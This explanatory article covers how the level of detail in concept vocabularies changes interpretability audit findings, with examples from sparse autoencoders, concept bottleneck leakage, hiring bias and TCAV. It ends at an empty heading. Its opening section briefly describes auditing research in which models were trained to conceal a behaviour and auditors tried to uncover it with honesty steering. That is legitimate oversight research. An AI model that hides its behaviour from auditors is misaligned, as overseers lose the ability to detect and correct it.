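# How the level of detail in a concept vocabulary changes what an interpretability audit concludes

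## Concept vocabularies and how their level of detail can alter a finding

An interpretability audit examines an AI model's internal workings to establish whether the model has some property, such as a bias against women, a habit of deceiving its users or a hidden goal. It is a form of alignment auditing, which *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) defines as "investigating AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviors". Much alignment auditing doesn't require looking inside the model. An auditor can send a language model matched job applications and count how often it answers "yes", as *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) did with fourteen models.

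An interpretability audit examines the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer. These numbers are unlabeled, so an auditor has to translate them into concepts such as "woman", "French text" or "deception" to report anything about them. The audit's concept vocabulary is the set of concepts available for this translation, and its granularity is how broad or narrow those concepts are. A coarse concept covers several fine ones, as "woman" covers both "mother" and "woman without children". The auditor cannot report a property that the vocabulary has no concept for, or distinguish two properties that the vocabulary covers with a single concept.

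### From numbers to concepts

A neural network processes an input in layers. The numbers it computes at an intermediate layer are called activations, and together they give the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions. Many interpretability methods assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, so that inputs with more of the concept lie further along it. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) write the activations as roughly the sum, over all concepts, of each concept's strength times its direction. This hypothesis may not hold for every concept. In some models, for instance, the days of the week seem to lie on a circle.

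A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction that researchers compute from a set of example inputs. The simplest way to compute one is to average the activations over examples that show the concept and subtract the average over examples that do not. Another way is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether the concept is present. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Shi and colleagues point out that probes can read many properties of the input even from networks with random, untrained weights.

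Testing whether a model uses a concept requires an intervention such as steering, in which the auditor adds a direction to the activations, or removes it, and observes how the output changes. Sheshadri and colleagues computed an "honesty" direction from pairs of honest and dishonest responses and added it at one layer of models that they had trained to conceal a behaviour. This did not help an automated investigator, which identified the concealed behaviour in 22.3% of its runs with honesty steering, compared with 35.5% with ordinary conversation alone.

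For detectors, such as a probe that flags lies, the usual measure is AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. With an AUROC of 0.9, a lie gets a higher score than an honest answer in nine out of ten pairs. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the detector ranks negative cases above positive ones more often than not.

A probe requires somebody to name the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a separate network that researchers train on the activations of the model under study. Its encoder turns the activations x into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero. Its decoder multiplies each entry by a direction of its own and adds up the results to give x̂, an approximation of x. Training minimises the average of

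‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

in the version that *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) sets out. The squared difference is the reconstruction loss, which is small when x̂ is close to x. The other term is the sparsity penalty: it adds up the sizes of the entries in z, and λ sets how heavily they count. Each entry of the list is a latent, and the number of latents is the dictionary size. Nothing in the formula concerns meaning. Labels come afterwards, when a person or a language model looks at the inputs on which a latent is most active and describes what they have in common.

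### Four choices in a vocabulary

Discussions of "fine-grained" concepts often conflate several choices that an auditor could make separately. Two of these are how broad each concept is and how many concepts the vocabulary holds. In SAEs, concepts tend to get narrower as their number grows, because a larger dictionary often splits a broad latent into narrower ones. But a vocabulary can also hold just two very narrow concepts ("mother returning after one year's leave", "mother returning after two") or a thousand broad topics. New concepts may also cover subjects the vocabulary had missed, leaving the old concepts as broad as they were.

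Concept vocabularies vary enormously in size. *Intervenable Concept Dynamics for Video Activity Forecasting* (2026) uses a fixed vocabulary of 128 concepts for each of its main datasets, while Shi and colleagues cite a dictionary of 16 million latents for OpenAI's GPT-4. The 128-concept study checks its vocabularies for duplicates, for overlap with the answers the model has to predict, and for concepts that are almost never or almost always active. Only the check on how often concepts are active bears on how broad they are, and it catches only the extremes. The size of a dictionary also doesn't measure how many concepts the model has, because researchers set the size before training. In a dictionary of 34 million latents for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, only about 12 million were ever active.

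Concept vocabularies also differ in who or what chose the concepts. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) distinguishes methods in which people annotate the training data with concepts from methods in which an algorithm learns the concepts without such annotation. Among tools for analysing a finished model, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) similarly contrasts CAVs, which need examples from people, with ACE, which extracts concepts from a dataset automatically. People tend to list what they already suspect. An algorithm may find a concept nobody had thought of, but it may also miss the one the audit needs.

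Annotators also choose how to word the label, and this choice is easy to overlook. Suppose a latent is active on résumés with a year's gap after the birth of a child. One annotator calls it "women", another "mothers" and a third "gaps in employment". The latent and its effect on the model's decisions are the same in each case, but a reader of the audit would see a charge of sex discrimination under the first label, a charge of discrimination against parents under the second, and a remark about work history under the third. *Position* (2025) distinguishes a feature, which it defines as a number that a latent computes, from a concept, which it defines as a description in natural language.

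Some researchers test their labels. The method in *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) names its concepts after the fact, from the phrases that activate them most. An automated auditor then scored 100 sampled concepts per dataset, from 1 to 5, on how well the evidence supported the name, how coherent the evidence was and how specific the name was. Such a test is useful because it is easy to come up with a plausible label. Shi and colleagues recount an experiment that Bolukbasi and colleagues published in 2021 on BERT, an early language model. Annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that scored highest on a coordinate of the model's activations, and in 82% of the sets that scored highest on a random direction. They found one in only 14% of random sets of sentences, so they were not seeing patterns everywhere. The high-scoring sentences did resemble one another, but the resemblance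 didn't show whether the direction mattered to the model.

The following sections list which choices varied in each of the nine cases: breadth, number, wording or who chose the concepts. This is necessary because many comparisons change several at once. An auditor who replaces twenty hand-picked concepts with a dictionary of 16,000 latents changes all four, so if the conclusion also changes, the level of detail is only one possible cause.

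### What merging does to an effect

Suppose an auditor measures how much a concept raises or lowers a model's score on each example and reports the average. If a coarse concept merges n fine ones, and the fine concept k has effect eₖ and makes up a share wₖ of the examples, then the coarse concept's average effect is

E = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ, where the shares add up to 1.

This identity follows from the definition of an average and assumes nothing about the network. The model determines the effects, but the shares depend on which examples the auditor happened to collect.

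Take an invented hiring model that adds 2 points to the score of a woman without children and subtracts 3 from the score of a mother, each against a comparable man. An auditor whose vocabulary contains only "woman" would get these results:

| Women without children in the examples | Mothers in the examples | Effect of "woman" |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | +1 |
| 60% | 40% | 0 |
| 20% | 80% | −2 |

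One auditor concludes that the model favours women, another that it is neutral and a third that it penalises them, although all three studied the same model and their calculations are correct. An auditor with both fine-grained concepts would find +2 and −3 in all three sets, provided each contained enough examples of both groups.

The identity also limits the damage. A weighted mean lies between its smallest and largest components, so if the fine effects all have the same sign, merging them cannot change it. It can still shrink the effect to almost nothing. A penalty of 3 that falls on one woman in twenty, with no effect on the rest, averages out at 0.15. (In Simpson's paradox a trend reverses although every subgroup agrees, but that requires the subgroups to have different shares on the two sides of a comparison, as when women apply for the harder jobs and the auditor compares raw averages.)

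The same arithmetic applies to the tools described above. If an auditor computes a broad concept's direction by subtracting averages, the result is the weighted mean of the fine concepts' directions, provided they all share the same baseline. Steering with that direction therefore also mixes their effects, at least when the steps are small enough that the output changes in proportion. Probes don't follow an exact formula like this, because training also favours whichever fine concept is easiest to separate. The AUROC for a broad concept is exactly the weighted mean of the AUROCs for its fine concepts if the negative cases stay the same. A lie detector that scores 0.95 on fabrications and 0.35 on misleading omissions will score 0.83 on a test set with 80% fabrications, which hides its tendency to rank omissions below the negative cases.

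*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) describes a real case of the problem in medicine. Researchers put patients on diets that raised or lowered total cholesterol, and reached contradictory conclusions about its effect on heart disease. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which raises the risk, and HDL, which on the standard account lowers it, so two diets can raise the total equally and have opposite effects. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) turns this into a toy model in which each type is either high (1) or low (0). A total of 1 then means a 90% chance of disease if the LDL is high and a 10% chance if the HDL is, so "the effect of a total of 1" has no single value. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) argues that the total can still be useful when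 the question is only whether cholesterol, as a pair of quantities, affects heart disease at all.

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes the standard illustration in fairness research. A population has equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women, and a classifier accepts exactly the black men and the white women. It therefore accepts half of each gender and half of each race. An audit by race and an audit by gender both find equal acceptance rates, although the rate for each combination of race and gender is either 100% or 0%.

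*Women may pay a "MOM PENALTY" when AI is used in hiring* (2023), from NYU Tandon School of Engineering, describes a test in which three chatbots of that year judged whether a résumé fitted a job category. Names that signalled race or gender did not bias the results, but gaps for parental leave and mentions of pregnancy did in at least one of the models. An audit that tested "gender" through names alone would have missed this bias because a woman's name on a résumé without a gap gives the model no sign of motherhood, not because opposite effects cancelled out.

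### What splitting does to an effect

A finer vocabulary can introduce its own error by splitting one large effect into several small ones. Suppose that "mother" lowers an applicant's score by 3 points, and that the vocabulary represents motherhood through six narrow features, each responsible for 0.5 points. An auditor who reports only effects larger than 1 point, in either direction, will report none of the six, even though the applicant still loses 3 points.

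This fragmentation can happen in two ways. The six features may all be active on the same résumé, so that their effects add up, and removing all six together would reveal the full 3-point effect. Or each feature may be active for a different sixth of the mothers and lower those mothers' scores by the full 3 points. Averaging over all mothers then gives an effect of 0.5 points per feature, which can be corrected by measuring each feature only where it is active.

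Lowering the threshold helps with both but has a drawback. An auditor who tests 10,000 latents at the conventional 5% significance level should expect about 500 positive results even if none of the latents has any effect. The usual correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which makes small real effects harder to detect. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of résumé screening by 13 models, shows the difficulty on a small scale. In one comparison, a version of Google's Gemini marked down only black men. The difference was large, at 1.3 standard deviations, but significant only without the correction, so it could be chance or a narrow bias that a coarser audit would miss. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* applies a less strict method to latents, which controls the proportion of false discoveries among reported results.

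Kearns and colleagues point out that if an auditor may define a group after seeing the results, any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of people it misclassified. They therefore restrict the audit to a structured family of groups that is defined beforehand.

### Four outcomes

When auditors examine one model at two levels of detail, a finding can be hidden, reversed, falsely produced, or unchanged. The finding is hidden if the model has a property that the audit misses at one level, as with "woman" at 60/40 or the six fragments of motherhood. It is reversed if the effect changes sign between levels. At 80/20, for example, the coarse audit reports a 1-point advantage for women, but a mother actually receives a 3-point penalty. The finding is falsely produced if the audit at one level detects a property the model does not have, either by chance among thousands of tests or because a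 label goes beyond the evidence. Otherwise the finding is unchanged, and an auditor would draw the same conclusion at either level even if the size of the effect differed.

When one audit is positive and the other negative, one vocabulary may have hidden a real finding, or the other may have produced a false one. Telling these cases apart takes evidence from outside the two vocabularies, such as a steering experiment, fresh examples or a model in which researchers planted the property themselves. A coarse audit can also give a new answer because the mix of examples changed, even if the vocabulary and the model did not. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* makes a similar point about medical treatments that come in several versions. "Starting breastfeeding" may mean a week or three months of it, exclusive or supplemented, so an estimate of its effect on infant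 weight may not apply in a setting where mothers breastfeed differently.

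## Image classifiers explained with fixed lists of concepts

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "bedroom" or the name of a bird species. An auditor can look for concepts that predict a finished classifier's output, or a developer can build a list of concepts into the classifier so that every decision has to pass through them. Researchers have studied both approaches closely, but seldom to find out how granularity affects the explanation. In several of their experiments, the explanation changes even though the concepts stay equally broad.

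### Explanations fitted after training

To explain a trained classifier, researchers run it on a probe dataset, a set of images that people have labelled with concepts such as "bed", "sky" and "dog". They then look for a relation between the classifier's outputs and the labels. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) examined how much the result depends on the images. They took a ResNet18 network that sorts pictures into 365 kinds of scene and explained it twice, once with the probe dataset ADE20k and once with Pascal. One of their methods was a regression that predicts the classifier's output from the concepts in the picture, with a penalty that keeps the number of concepts small.

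With ADE20k, the concepts with the largest weights for a hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard. With Pascal, they were plaything and road. The researchers also labelled 123 neurons with concepts, and 60 of them received very different labels from the two datasets. Neuron 239, for example, was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. For other neurons, the labels differed only in breadth, such as "plant" with ADE20k and "potted plant" with Pascal. The researchers then computed two CAVs, one from each dataset, for each of 32 concepts found in both. The CAVs recognised their concepts reasonably well, but the two for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

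Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the mix of images is the cause. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. They recommend a probe dataset that resembles the classifier's training data, but concede that few datasets have the necessary labels.

The researchers also found that concepts were often harder to learn than the scenes they were used to explain. Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" assumes that the classifier first finds the bed, which is doubtful if beds are harder to recognise than bedrooms. The researchers trained a simple classifier for each concept and scored it by normalised average precision, a measure of ranking quality that makes rare and common categories comparable. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. For the bird images described below, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species. They also examined the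 five most important concepts in the explanations of each of ten random scenes. Of these 50 concepts, 36 were harder to learn than the scene they explained, including all five for both "bathroom" and "kitchen". The classifier may well recognise a bathroom without recognising the shower, in which case "shower" is correlated with its decision but isn't a step towards it. Narrower concepts are probably harder still, since they tend to be rarer and to take up less of the picture, but the study did not test this.

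People also have trouble with long lists. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk and had some of them mark which concepts on a list were present in an image, then guess which of four scenes the classifier had chosen. With 8 concepts, they recognised 71.7% of those present and took a median of 17.4 seconds per image. With 32 concepts, they recognised 56.8% and took 46.2 seconds. The longer list didn't help them predict the classifier's choice, which they guessed correctly 64.8% of the time with 8 concepts and 63.6% with 32, compared with 60.0% for people who saw only example images. When participants had to trade simplicity against correctness, 82% preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64, the longest option.

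This suggests a limit of about 32 concepts, at least for people with little experience of machine learning. Developers looking for a fault might accept more. The limit applies to the number of concepts a reader sees at once, not to the size of the vocabulary. An auditor can search a dictionary of 16,000 latents and report only ten, but the finding then depends partly on how the auditor chose those ten.

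*UFO* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) shows how much that rule can matter. The researchers again explained a ResNet18 trained on scenes. Each explanation consists of two linear functions, one from the network's internal features to concepts and one from the concepts to the scene, and the fitting procedure keeps only 16 or 32 concepts. The researchers encoded the concepts as yes-or-no labels, probabilities or unrestricted numbers, and fitted the explanation to reproduce either all of the classifier's scores or only its final choice, which gives six settings.

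For each scene, they compared the ten most heavily weighted concepts under every pair of settings. The median overlap was 1 concept out of 10 when the classifier distinguished 365 fine-grained scenes (of which they analysed the 20 most common) or 16 groups of scenes, and 2 when it only had to separate indoor from outdoor. These overlaps are not far from chance, since two random sets of ten from a list of 309 candidates would share about 0.3 concepts on average, and sets from a shorter list would share more. With yes-or-no labels, the top three concepts for "bedroom" were bed, building and pillow under one objective and cap, buffet and saucepan under the other.

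The words "grouped" and "fine-grained" describe the scenes, not the concepts. UFO varied the fitting objective and how the concepts were encoded, but not how broad the concepts were. The researchers also removed strongly correlated concepts from the 309 separately for each encoding, so settings with different encodings started with slightly different lists. That cannot explain the bedroom example, because both settings used the same encoding. Two audits of one classifier can therefore name almost entirely different concepts even when their vocabularies have the same level of detail.

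Letting an algorithm find the concepts does not solve this. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, found that many methods that discover concepts automatically produce explanations that look convincing but do not reproduce the model's outputs. Earlier tests had not detected this. When the researchers replaced every concept's importance with a random number, one of these tests still gave a perfect score. Another gave a completely random explanation a higher score than one that was correct by construction.

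### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model has the concepts built in, so nobody has to guess afterwards which ones are related to its output. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) applies the design to CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, using a vocabulary of 112 yes-or-no attributes that describe features such as wing colour and beak shape. The first part of the model, g, turns the image x into one score per attribute, ĉ = g(x). The second part, f, predicts the species from those 112 scores alone, ŷ = f(ĉ). A developer can turn almost any network into this kind of model by resizing one layer to 112 units and adding a penalty for wrong attributes during training.

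There are three ways to train the two parts:

- In independent training, f learns from the true attributes and g learns separately to predict them.
- In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from the scores that g produces.
- In joint training, both learn at once by minimising the error on the species plus λ times the error on the attributes. A small λ lets g adjust its scores to help with the species.

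Joint training was the most accurate way to train a bottleneck model on the birds. It misidentified 19.9% of them, compared with 24.0% for independent training and 17.5% for an ordinary network without a bottleneck. Its attribute predictions were wrong only 3.1% of the time. Koh and colleagues had set each species' attributes by majority vote, so if most crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labeled as having them. The labels therefore describe the species more than the particular photograph.

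A user can also correct a bottleneck model's score for a concept by hand and see whether the prediction changes. In a second application, to knee x-rays, a radiologist could correct the score for an apparent bone spur that is only an artefact of the image. This makes the design attractive for an audit. The decision depends only on the listed concepts, so the auditor seems to need only to read the list and the weights. If the list contains no concept of gender, the model apparently cannot use gender.

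### Leakage through the scores

Because a score is a number and not just a yes or no, it can carry more information than its name describes, contrary to what that argument assumes. A reader would take scores of 0.91 and 0.94 for "black wing" to both mean that the wing is probably black, but the second part of the model can treat them as different signals.

Leakage is this extra information. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as

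I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where y is the label, c the yes-or-no ("hard") concepts, ĉ the numerical ("soft") scores, and H the remaining uncertainty. The formula gives the amount by which the scores reduce uncertainty about the label for somebody who already knows the hard concepts. Without leakage it is zero. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) locates the fault in what training asks for. Ordinary training requires that one can predict the concept from its internal representation. It doesn't require the reverse, that one can predict the representation from the concept, and so the representation may contain anything else as well. The "minimal" models in that paper add the missing requirement.

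The first experiments on leakage date from 2021. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) used the knee x-rays, where the task is to grade osteoarthritis using ten clinical concepts. They cut the list from ten concepts to one. A predictor given the true value of that one concept had an error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept, and a working bottleneck should do about as well. The jointly trained models had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 that joint training reached with all ten concepts. An auditor would have reported that such a model grades arthritis from a single clinical sign, when the concept did not name most of the relevant information passing through the bottleneck. Independent and sequential training gave errors much closer to those of the predictor given the true concept. The experiment varied the number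 of concepts but not their breadth.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found leakage without joint training. They trained a model to score handwritten digits on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and only afterwards used those scores to predict whether a digit was odd or even. They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true concepts were always "no" and the predictions should have been right half the time. They were right 69% of the time. The score for "is a 4" still carried information about the other digits because it depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and other digits, and this distance differs between, say, a 9 and a 0.

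Their other experiment is closer to an audit with a missing concept. They generated data from three independent quantities and asked whether at least two were positive, but the concept list included only two of the three. When exactly one of the listed quantities is positive, the answer depends on the third. A classifier given only the true values of the two listed concepts would therefore have to guess in half of all cases, which limits its AUROC to 0.875. The bottleneck model reached 0.999. Each of its two named scores also predicted the missing concept with an AUROC of about 0.75, even though the three quantities were independent.

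| Experiment | Concepts on the list | True concepts alone | Bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee x-rays (error, lower is better) | 1 of 10 | 0.59–0.80 | 0.44–0.50 |
| Odd or even digits (accuracy) | 2, both irrelevant | 50% expected | 69% |
| Two of three positive (AUROC) | 2 of 3 | 0.875 | 0.999 |

*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* describes a 2022 proposal to reduce leakage by adding unlabelled concepts to the bottleneck, on the view that leakage occurs because the bottleneck is too small. Mahinpei and colleagues had already tried adding one spare slot in their synthetic task. The slot did not reliably capture the missing concept, and sometimes contained information about the two named concepts instead. When they used random concepts with no meaning, leakage grew with the number of concepts, so a longer list does not by itself prevent leakage.

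Concept scores rounded to yes or no carry less information beyond the concepts themselves than soft scores do. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that models with soft scores did well on artificial tasks in which the concepts were uninformative, and that accuracy fell to nearly 50% after rounding. Rounding doesn't fully prevent the problem, since Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can together reveal a good deal about simple images.

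Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, name two causes of leakage: an insufficient concept list and a concept predictor too simple to represent how concepts depend on each other. As *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) explains, they kept the concepts hard and added a side channel, a separate path for whatever the list omits. They also had the model predict the concepts in sequence, so that each prediction could take the earlier ones into account. The side channel helps auditors because it is visible. They can no longer claim that the named concepts fully explain the model's output, but they can report that something else contributed.

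Newer models still differ widely in how much they leak. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests this by shuffling the concept labels so that they no longer match the images. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance, which is 10% on a task with ten classes and 1% on one with a hundred. The paper's own model and a hard bottleneck stayed at or near chance, and a third design reached 5% on the task with a hundred classes. A "label-free" bottleneck, whose concepts need no human annotation, was almost as accurate with the shuffled labels as with the true ones. Replacing the predicted concepts with their true values improved the other three models but sharply reduced the accuracy of the label-free one, which suggests that it had been relying on something other than the concepts.

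### Why "no gender concept used" can be wrong

Imagine a bottleneck model that recommends applicants based on two concepts, "experienced" and "qualified". Its developers train it jointly on past decisions that favoured men. Gender is not on the concept list, so an auditor who reads the list and the weights reports that the model does not use gender.

This situation matches the synthetic task of Mahinpei and colleagues, with gender as the missing third quantity. The label depends on gender, the list omits it, and joint training rewards the model for encoding it in the other scores. If the synthetic results held here, the score for "experienced" would distinguish men from women with an AUROC of about 0.75 even if men and women were equally experienced. The reported weights would also be wrong. In the synthetic task, one of the named concepts appeared more important than it was, so the auditor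 might miss gender and overstate the importance of experience.

Adding "gender" to the list would help only partly. Even when all three concepts were on the list, Mahinpei and colleagues could predict each concept from the scores of the others with an AUROC above 0.6. The weight on "gender" could therefore understate how much the model uses gender. Splitting "experienced" into ten narrower concepts would not solve the problem either, because none of the ten would be gender.

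A better check is to try to predict gender from the true values of the listed concepts, then from the model's scores, and compare the results. If only the scores predict gender, there is leakage. If the true values also predict it, the concepts are at least partly proxies for gender, as years of uninterrupted employment might be. Hard concepts would not remove this second problem. In either case, as with any probe, the auditor still has to change the scores to find out whether the decisions depend on the gender information.

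The leakage experiments above used digits, x-rays, ordinary photographs and synthetic data, and none involved a protected attribute such as gender or race. They show that a bottleneck model can use information that is not on its concept list, but they don't measure how often such models use gender without listing it in practice.

### Splitting broad concepts

If a short list forces information into the wrong place, one response is to find and name the finer concepts within each broad one. Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, do this with concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a vector of many numbers instead of a bottleneck model's single score. For a concept such as "contains vegetables", the researchers collect the model's vectors over the training images and train separate SAEs on those from images with and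 without vegetables. They treat each latent as a possible sub-concept, such as "contains onions", and call the procedure concept splitting. They then train a new model, a HiCEM, with the broad concepts at the top and the sub-concepts underneath.

On a task built from handwritten digits, an ordinary bottleneck model was right 23% of the time and a concept embedding model 92%, although both had the same broad concepts and predicted them equally well. The embedding model's vectors must therefore contain a great deal of information about the digits that the concept names do not cover. This information would count as leakage in a bottleneck model, but here it is used to find the sub-concepts.

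Splitting concepts into sub-concepts reduced accuracy only slightly. On the birds, the HiCEM scored 74%, against 76% for the concept embedding model it came from and 80% for a network without concepts. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the corresponding figures were 78%, 79% and 77%. The HiCEMs recognised the discovered sub-concepts with AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.93. Correcting a sub-concept by hand often improved the final prediction, though for some sub-concepts it had no effect or made the prediction slightly worse.

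Twenty people judged the automatically named sub-concepts from ImageNet. They accepted the name as an example of the broad concept, or as the same thing, in 67.9% of cases, compared with 4.0% for random words. They agreed that an image showed the sub-concept the method had assigned to it in 54.8% of cases, compared with 0.9% for random images. Both differences are large, but random words and images are weak baselines. An auditor would care more about the 38.7% of cases in which participants said the image did not show the named sub-concept.

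Outside ImageNet, Hill and colleagues calculated AUROCs only for the discovered sub-concepts that matched a bank of concepts they had prepared in advance. The results show that concept splitting can recover distinctions that researchers expected and withheld, but not how well it finds distinctions nobody had thought of, which is what an auditor of an unfamiliar model would need it to do.

*Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models* (Panousis, Ienco and Marcos, 2023) describes an older design with two levels of concepts built in. The model compares the whole image with broad concepts and each of 16 patches of the image with narrow ones. In the linked version, the broad concepts present in the image determine which narrow ones the model may consider. Linking raised the accuracy of the narrow level from 59.6% to 73.2% on birds and from 58.2% to 78.5% on ImageNet, but barely changed the accuracy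 of the broad level.

The broad concepts in this experiment were the names of the classes. When the broad level chose "Arctic fox", it passed a list of fox attributes to the narrow level. The narrow level may therefore have done better because it received much of the answer, rather than because context makes fine concepts more informative. The poor match between predicted and real attributes supports this suspicion. Panousis and colleagues divided the number of attributes that were both predicted and present by the number that were either, and got only 17.6% for individual bird photographs, though the unlinked versions scored lower still, at about 10%. Plain accuracy on the same attributes was 81%, because most attributes are absent from most birds and a model can score well by leaving them out.

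*Multi-Granularity Concept Whitening for Neural Network Interpretability* (Barton, Le and colleagues, 2026) imposes the hierarchy on the activations. The method removes correlations between the activations at one layer and rotates the result so that single axes line up with concepts. Each broad concept gets a group of axes, some for labelled sub-concepts and at least one left free. To test the method, the researchers labelled black, green, red and white napes (the back of a bird's neck) and included birds with blue napes without labelling the colour. The free axis in the "nape colour" group responded most strongly to birds that shared an unlabelled colour, apparently the blue-naped ones. Several of the images that most strongly activated the green-nape axis showed birds in front of green leaves.

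On the birds, the axes detected their concepts with an average AUROC of 0.80 for 9 sub-concepts and 0.82 for 36, compared with 0.69 and 0.77 for a bottleneck model. Most versions lost less than 2 percentage points of classification accuracy, and none lost more than 5. Barton and colleagues did not test interventions or ask users, so it remains unclear whether the classifier relies on these axes in the way their names suggest. The free axis is still a sensible idea for an audit, since somebody might notice an unlisted concept there. But the auditor must already have guessed the right broad concept, because a free axis under "nape colour" will not reveal anything about the background.

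### One neuron described at two levels

*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) comes closest to varying breadth alone. Its method explains a single neuron of a trained network. The user provides any list of concepts, and a segmentation model marks where each one appears in an image. A search then looks for the combination of up to three concepts, such as "(cat AND white) OR dog", whose location best matches the areas where the neuron is active. The match score is the area where the two overlap divided by the total area they cover.

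They described neuron 19 of a bird classifier using different vocabularies. A vocabulary of whole-bird concepts (species, colours and shapes) produced a description in terms of species and coloured birds. When the vocabulary contained only bird parts, the same neuron was described as a detector of particular parts. The network, the neuron and its activations were the same each time. A vocabulary that combined all levels matched the neuron best, but the search was limited to three concepts, so it left out some that the separate vocabularies had revealed.

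Both descriptions can be true, because a patch of an image can belong to a red bird and to its wing at once. But an auditor could conclude from the first that the classifier has learned species as wholes, and from the second that it assembles them from parts. Knowing where the neuron activates isn't enough to tell which conclusion is right, and La Rosa and Gilpin did not intervene on the neuron to see what it contributes to the classification.

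In their user study, a hundred participants rated explanations from 1 to 5. For the bird classifier, a method with a fixed general-purpose vocabulary often produced "bird" or "animal" as the explanation. It scored highest for matching the image (3.83, against 3.32 for the open vocabulary) but much lower for relevance to the task (2.59, against 4.30). "Bird" is an accurate description of the image, but it doesn't explain how the classifier tells 200 species apart.

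An unsuitable vocabulary can also produce a false finding. When the researchers explained the bird classifier with ADE20k's images and labels, some of its neurons matched "pool table" and "car", which are irrelevant to the bird photographs it learned from. The neurons had responded to something in unfamiliar pictures, and the method reported the best match in the list. The vocabulary and the probe images changed together, so the error may come from either or both.

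## An abuse detector tested for broad and narrow kinds of hate

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) requires only examples of the concept an auditor wants to test, whereas explaining a classifier with a fixed list of concepts requires data labelled with the whole list. *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors* (Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2022) applied TCAV to classifiers that detect abusive posts. One of these classifiers responded to hate in general and to openly abusive posts about Asian people, but weakly or not at all to posts that expressed anti-Asian prejudice indirectly. An auditor who tested only for hate in general would have missed this weakness.

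### How TCAV works

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV for image classifiers. To find out whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, an auditor takes four steps:

1. Collect pictures of striped objects and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network, record the activations at one layer and train a linear classifier to separate them. The CAV, v, is the vector perpendicular to the boundary between the two sets, pointing towards the striped pictures.
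3. For each picture x of a zebra, compute how fast the "zebra" score rises or falls as the activations move along v. If f(x) is the activations and h is the rest of the network, which turns them into the score, this directional derivative is S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v. It is the limit of [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε as ε shrinks to zero.
4. Report the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive. This is the TCAV score.

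A score of 0.9 means that a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score for nine out of ten zebra pictures. It doesn't measure how much the zebra score rises, because a tiny increase counts the same as a large one.

Any set of pictures yields a CAV, even if the pictures have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with new random pictures, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value they expect if the concept has no influence. In one layer, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed this test.

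One test of TCAV checked the method against a known answer, using four networks trained on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image. The networks differed in how often their training captions were wrong. A network that relies on captions should do badly on pictures without them, and the TCAV scores for the picture and the caption closely followed the networks' accuracy on such pictures. When 50 people tried to judge from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most, whether a network relied more on the picture or the caption, they were right only 52% of the time.

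Kim and colleagues then tested two widely used image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3, for the concepts of gender and race, which were not among either network's labels. "Female" was highly relevant to the class "apron". One racial group was highly relevant to "ping-pong ball", an association other researchers had already noticed.

### "Man" as a bag of concepts

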